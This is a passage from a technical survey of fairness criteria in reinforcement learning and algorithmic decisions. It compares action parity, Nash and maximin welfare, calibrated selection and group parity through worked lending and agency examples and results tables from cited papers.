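Q\*(serve group 2) = 0.8 + max(1, 1.6) = 2.4

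The action-parity constraint therefore reverses, and the agency may no longer serve group 1 more often than group 2 in the first round, even though the immediate benefits haven't changed.

| Rule | What the agency does | Group 1's expected benefit | Group 2's expected benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Serves group 2 twice | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Calibrated selection on two-round totals | Serves group 1 twice with probability 0.4, otherwise group 2 twice | 0.8 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
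| Nash welfare of expected returns | Tosses one coin and serves the winner twice | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Maximin of expected returns, or equal returns | Serves group 1 twice with probability 6/11, otherwise group 2 twice | 1.09 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| Expected Nash welfare | Serves each group once | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Calibrated selection needs extra assumptions to give an answer. Suppose the agency always makes the best choice in the second round, the outcomes are independent, and ties are split evenly. Starting with group 1 then always produces a total of 2. Starting with group 2 produces 0 with probability 0.12, 2 with probability 0.56 and 4 with probability 0.32. Starting with group 2 gives the better total with probability 0.32 + 0.56/2 = 0.6, so the split between groups 1 and 2 is 40/60. If the agency also uses calibrated selection in the second round, the totals change and the split becomes about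 41/59. An agency that looked only at the current round would start with a 60/40 split.

Maximin again violates action parity, but in the opposite direction. Group 2 now gains more from service, so the agency must start with group 1 more than half the time to equalize returns. Nash welfare is compatible with action parity in both versions, but only because maximizing it gives equal probabilities in the first round.

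Under Nash welfare, the agency has to toss the coin once and keep to the result in both rounds. If it tossed again in the second round, the expected benefits would be (1, 1) instead of (1, 1.2), because it would often prepare group 2 for a second round of service and then not provide it. An agency that maximised Nash welfare from scratch in the second round would toss again, which is another case of the dynamic inconsistency that Siddique and colleagues describe.

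One coin toss for both rounds also leaves one group with nothing in every episode, so its expected Nash welfare is 0. Serving each group once produces (1, 2) with probability 0.4 and (1, 0) otherwise, so its expected Nash welfare is 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57. Fan and colleagues would prefer this plan, while the argument of *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* supports the coin toss. When each group is served once, the total is a quarter below the highest possible. The coin toss dominates that plan in expected returns, since group 1 gets 1 either way and group 2 gets 1.2 instead of 0.8.

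Action parity forbids serving each group once, in either order, though many people would consider taking turns the obvious fair solution. Starting with group 1 favours the action with the lower Q-value in the first round. Starting with group 2 and then switching to group 1 does so in the second round, where serving group 1 is worth 1 and serving group 2 again is worth 1.6.

Expected Nash welfare has its own weakness, which is that it can rate a useful action and a useless one equally. Suppose the agency serves group 2 first and fails. One group will now end with nothing whatever the agency does next, so the Nash welfare for that episode is 0. Serving group 2 again, with an 80% chance of success, therefore scores no higher than doing something useless.

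The second round also increases how much an agency can lose through ignorance. An agency that always serves group 1 never sees group 2's chance rise to 0.8. Its forecasts for group 2 remain accurate for the policy it follows, and it loses 0.4 per episode without noticing. Action parity requires the agency to keep trying group 2 until it has evidence about the long-term value of doing so.

### Parity constraints as hidden welfare weights

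A parity constraint limits a gap and a welfare function produces a score, but the two are closely related when a decision-maker makes a single round of decisions. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* that, in this setting, a bank that maximises profit subject to a parity constraint makes the same decisions as one that maximises a weighted combination of profit and social welfare, for some definition of welfare.

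The connection works through thresholds. Without a constraint, the bank makes every loan with a positive expected profit. Under demographic parity or equal opportunity, it uses a separate profit threshold t_j for each group j. It lends below break-even in the disadvantaged group, where t_j is negative, and turns down some profitable loans in the advantaged group, where t_j is positive. Now suppose the bank has no constraint but gives each loan to group j a welfare score w_j, and lends whenever

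(1 − c) × expected profit + c × w_j ≥ 0

where c is the weight on welfare. This produces the same decisions if

w_j = −t_j × (1 − c)/c

Suppose parity leads the bank to accept an expected loss of up to 0.2 on loans to group A and to require an expected profit of at least 0.1 on loans to group B. With c = 1/2, the welfare scores are 0.2 for A and −0.1 for B. The negative score means the bank acts as if a loan to B harmed society, although the borrowers may benefit. A designer may adopt a parity constraint even though they would never choose the welfare function it implies.

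The scores are not unique. Changing c rescales them, and Rolf and colleagues also construct scores that vary with an applicant's expected profit, so that one set covers every level of strictness. On American credit data, this method gave non-zero scores only to applicants fairly close to break-even. Applicants far below break-even scored zero because even strict parity would not get them a loan. The implied welfare function therefore gives no weight to the people worst placed to borrow.

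In the agency's problem, the implied weights show what the agency gives up for equality. In one round, equal returns require weights of 4/9 on group 1 and 5/9 on group 2. With two rounds, the weights become 6/11 and 5/11, so the same parity rule now gives group 1 the larger weight. At these weights, however, every mixture of serving only group 1 and serving only group 2 gives the same weighted sum, so the weights allow equal returns but don't select them. The bank in the earlier Lagrangian example had the same problem, which is why its policy kept switching between lending to B and refusing.

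Hu and Chen (2019) take the connection further in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, showing that any set of yes-or-no decisions from a trained classifier is also the best choice for a planner who maximises some weighted sum of individual utilities. The existence of such weights is therefore no evidence that the decisions are fair, which depends on who gets the large weights.

Hu and Chen also proved that tightening a parity constraint can leave both groups worse off. For example, tightening might halve the gap between two groups by cutting approvals from 50 to 45 in group A and from 60 to 50 in group B. This can't happen in Rolf and colleagues' model of a bank, because tightening demographic parity there always lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group. Hu and Chen's classifier must separate all applicants with one linear boundary, so it can't adjust each group's threshold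 independently. They found such losses on a standard income data set.

Stating the welfare score openly lets readers see how much of another goal is lost by raising it. Rolf and colleagues estimated the trade-off between engagement and quality for 39,817 YouTube videos, counting a video as lower quality if it seemed likely to promote a conspiracy theory. Compared with the policy that had the most engagement, accepting 0.1% less engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. When quality already had a high weight, raising it a further 0.3% reduced engagement by 5.2%.

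An explicit welfare score also has to be accurate. In a test on choosing which abalone to harvest, the welfare score measured how sustainable each catch was. With only 16 training examples, the predicted scores were so inaccurate that giving them any weight lowered actual welfare.

### Which kind of parity does a welfare function imply?

In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) first choose who gets a benefit by maximising α-fair welfare, then check whether the result satisfies any of the usual parity criteria.

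In their model, person i has a utility of b_i if rejected and a_i + b_i if selected, and only a fixed number of people can be selected. The best policy selects those whose selection raises welfare most. At α = 1, the increase for each person is

log(a_i + b_i) − log(b_i)

A person who starts with 1 and gains 0.5 therefore has the same claim as a person who starts with 2 and gains 1, because both end up with one and a half times what they had. At α = 0, only the size of the gain counts, so the second person has the stronger claim. As α rises, the starting position matters more.

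Chen and colleagues assume that the protected group starts with less. In one scenario, its members also gain somewhat less from being selected, for example because they are less likely to get a job after an interview. When 60% of the population is selected, α-fair welfare produces demographic parity at α = 0.83. Above that value, it selects a larger share of the protected group than of everyone else. Demographic parity usually corresponds to an α below 1, so Nash welfare (α = 1) often selects the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than everyone else.

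This changes when selection can do harm. In another scenario, a third of the protected group would be worse off if selected, as when a borrower can't repay a mortgage and loses their home. If the overall selection rate is 80%, demographic parity requires selecting some of these people. No value of α justifies that, because maximizing α-fair welfare never means selecting someone who would be worse off while others could still gain.

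The other criteria depend on how many people are qualified. When places are scarce, equal opportunity (which Chen and colleagues call equalized odds) usually corresponds to a smaller α than demographic parity does. When there are exactly as many places as qualified people, equal opportunity requires selecting all the qualified people and no one else, so it adds no requirement beyond accuracy. Equal success rates among those selected, which they call predictive rate parity, hold almost automatically when places are scarce, since nearly everyone selected is qualified. These conclusions assume that the best-placed members of each group are always selected first.

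In the agency's problem, equal returns match maximin, the limit as α grows without bound. This seems to point the other way, but Chen and colleagues equalise selection rates, not returns. Giving the two groups an equal chance of service means p = 1/2, which is what α = 1 selects. Whether parity is a stronger or weaker demand than some welfare function therefore depends on what is to be equal.

The newest of these results covers both parity and welfare. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider one-shot yes-or-no decisions and any fairness score based on the groups' average benefits, such as the gap between groups, the benefit of the worst-off group, or a score that gives extra weight to disadvantaged groups. They prove that every Pareto-optimal trade-off between the decision-maker's utility and such a score applies a threshold for each group to its members' chances of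 success.

The bank can end up accepting people *below* the threshold instead of above it. Suppose a group has 50 applicants who repay with probability 0.9 and 50 who repay with probability 0.6. The bank and the borrower each gain 1 from a repaid loan, while a default costs the bank 0.5 and the borrower 1. The table shows what happens if equality with a poorer group limits these applicants' total benefit to 10.

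| Whom the bank lends to | Loans | Borrowers' expected benefit | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only applicants at 0.9 | 12.5 on average | 10 | 10.6 |
| Only applicants at 0.6 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

The bank earns almost twice as much by refusing its best borrowers, because loans to riskier people use up less of the permitted benefit. The groups end up equal, but within this group the people most likely to repay get no loans. This also violates any version of action parity that compares applicants, because the bank prefers those who are worth less to it.

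Wilms and Heitz found that a bank can locate the best trade-offs knowing only the payoffs and how success probabilities are distributed in each group. Leaving group membership out of the data doesn't necessarily prevent an algorithm from treating groups differently. In one of their examples, an algorithm without access to the protected attribute still applied different thresholds to different groups, presumably by using other features correlated with it.

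None of these connections extends automatically to an MDP, where the policy changes who applies next. Adding a single round reversed the agency's implied weights.

### Equal actions and equal outcomes together

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies one-shot decisions in which a designer wants groups to be treated alike and to do equally well. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, a policy has *action fairness* if every group has the same chance of each action, and *outcome fairness* if every group has the same expected outcome.

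Despite the similar names, action fairness compares how often different groups get the same action, whereas action parity compares different actions in the same state. Suppose two applicants have identical records, but lending has a higher Q-value than refusing for the applicant from group A and a lower one for the applicant from group B. Action parity requires the bank to lend to A's applicant at least half the time and to B's at most half the time. Action fairness requires the bank to lend to both with the same probability, so it can satisfy both rules only by lending to each applicant with probability one half.

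As with the earlier bank that approved both groups at the same rate, equal actions don't guarantee equal outcomes. Bian and colleagues proved that a policy with both kinds of fairness exists only if neither group does better under both actions. Suppose women do better than men by 0.1 if admitted to a job-training programme and worse by 0.3 if rejected. If everyone has a 75% chance of admission, the differences cancel:

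0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0

No other admission rate works. If women do worse than men whether or not they are admitted, the programme has to give women and men different chances of admission to equalise outcomes, and even that may not be enough.

When exact double fairness is impossible, the method looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal on the two kinds of unfairness, then picks the one with the highest value to the decision-maker. Minimising a weighted sum of the two measures can miss some of these policies, so the method minimises the larger of the two weighted measures instead. Suppose three policies have action and outcome unfairness of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). With weights of 0.5, the larger weighted measure is 5, 5 and 3, so the method selects the third policy, which no weighted sum would select.

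Bian and colleagues tested it on 18,276 Belgian car-insurance records and on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, with gender as the protected attribute. In the insurance data, the action was to label a driver high-risk or low-risk, and simulated premiums determined the value. In the programme data, the value was the chance of later working in a start-up, and at most 179 applicants could be admitted.

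| Method | Insurance: value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness | Training: value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Action fairness only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Outcome fairness only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Double fairness | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

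The double-fairness policy lost less value than either single-fairness policy in both tests. In the insurance data, its value was still about 8% lower than the value-only policy's, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the double-fairness policy doesn't compromise revenue.

The training result also doesn't match the definition. The policy that considered only action fairness was fairer on both measures, so the double-fairness policy can't be Pareto-optimal on the two kinds of unfairness. The method allows some slack for estimation error, and with only 335 people this slack was presumably wide enough to admit a less fair policy with a higher value. That may be a sensible compromise, but the designer then determines how much fairness the agency gives up by setting the size of the slack.

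### The costs side by side

The approaches also differ in the records they require. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) separates criteria that need a known correct action, such as equal opportunity, from those that don't, such as demographic parity. The paper also notes that group criteria can't detect unfair treatment of individuals, and that meeting individual criteria doesn't ensure fairness between groups.

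The table lists these requirements alongside the other drawbacks. Its "parties" are the users, groups or objectives that each have their own component of the reward.

| Approach | Who is protected | When | Information needed | Cost in learning or computation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal set | Nobody in particular, until someone chooses a policy | On average over episodes | A separate reward for each party | The set can grow exponentially | Very unequal policies remain in the set |
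| Welfare of expected returns | All parties, usually with priority for the worst-off | On average over episodes | Returns on a common scale, or with a known zero for Nash welfare | Polynomial planning for many concave functions; the best policy may be random and depend on the starting state | Every single episode can be unequal |
| Expected welfare | All parties, usually with priority for the worst-off | Within each episode | The same, plus a record of what each party has received | Expected Nash welfare is hard even to approximate | Can reject a policy that is better on average for every party |
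| Action parity | People whom the available actions represent | At every decision, including during learning | Reliable estimates of Q-values | Exponential in the number of states for the exact rule, and in the planning horizon for the approximate-action version | Allows endless coin tosses and treats the decision-maker's reward as merit |
| Calibrated selection | Each option, in proportion to its chance of being best | At every decision, once learned | The full distribution of outcomes and how they are correlated | Moderate learning time, then a permanent loss of reward | Often chooses options that are worse on average |
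| Calibration within groups | People who are the subject of predictions | Whenever the agent makes a prediction, under the current policy | Outcomes for each group | Enough data for every group and a new check after each change of policy | Accurate predictions can support harmful decisions |
| Group parity | Members of chosen groups, on average | At each step or over an episode, depending on the rule | Group membership and outcomes, sometimes including those of people refused | Manageable for returns with a known safe policy; NP-hard in general for constraints at every step | Closes the gap by making a group worse off |
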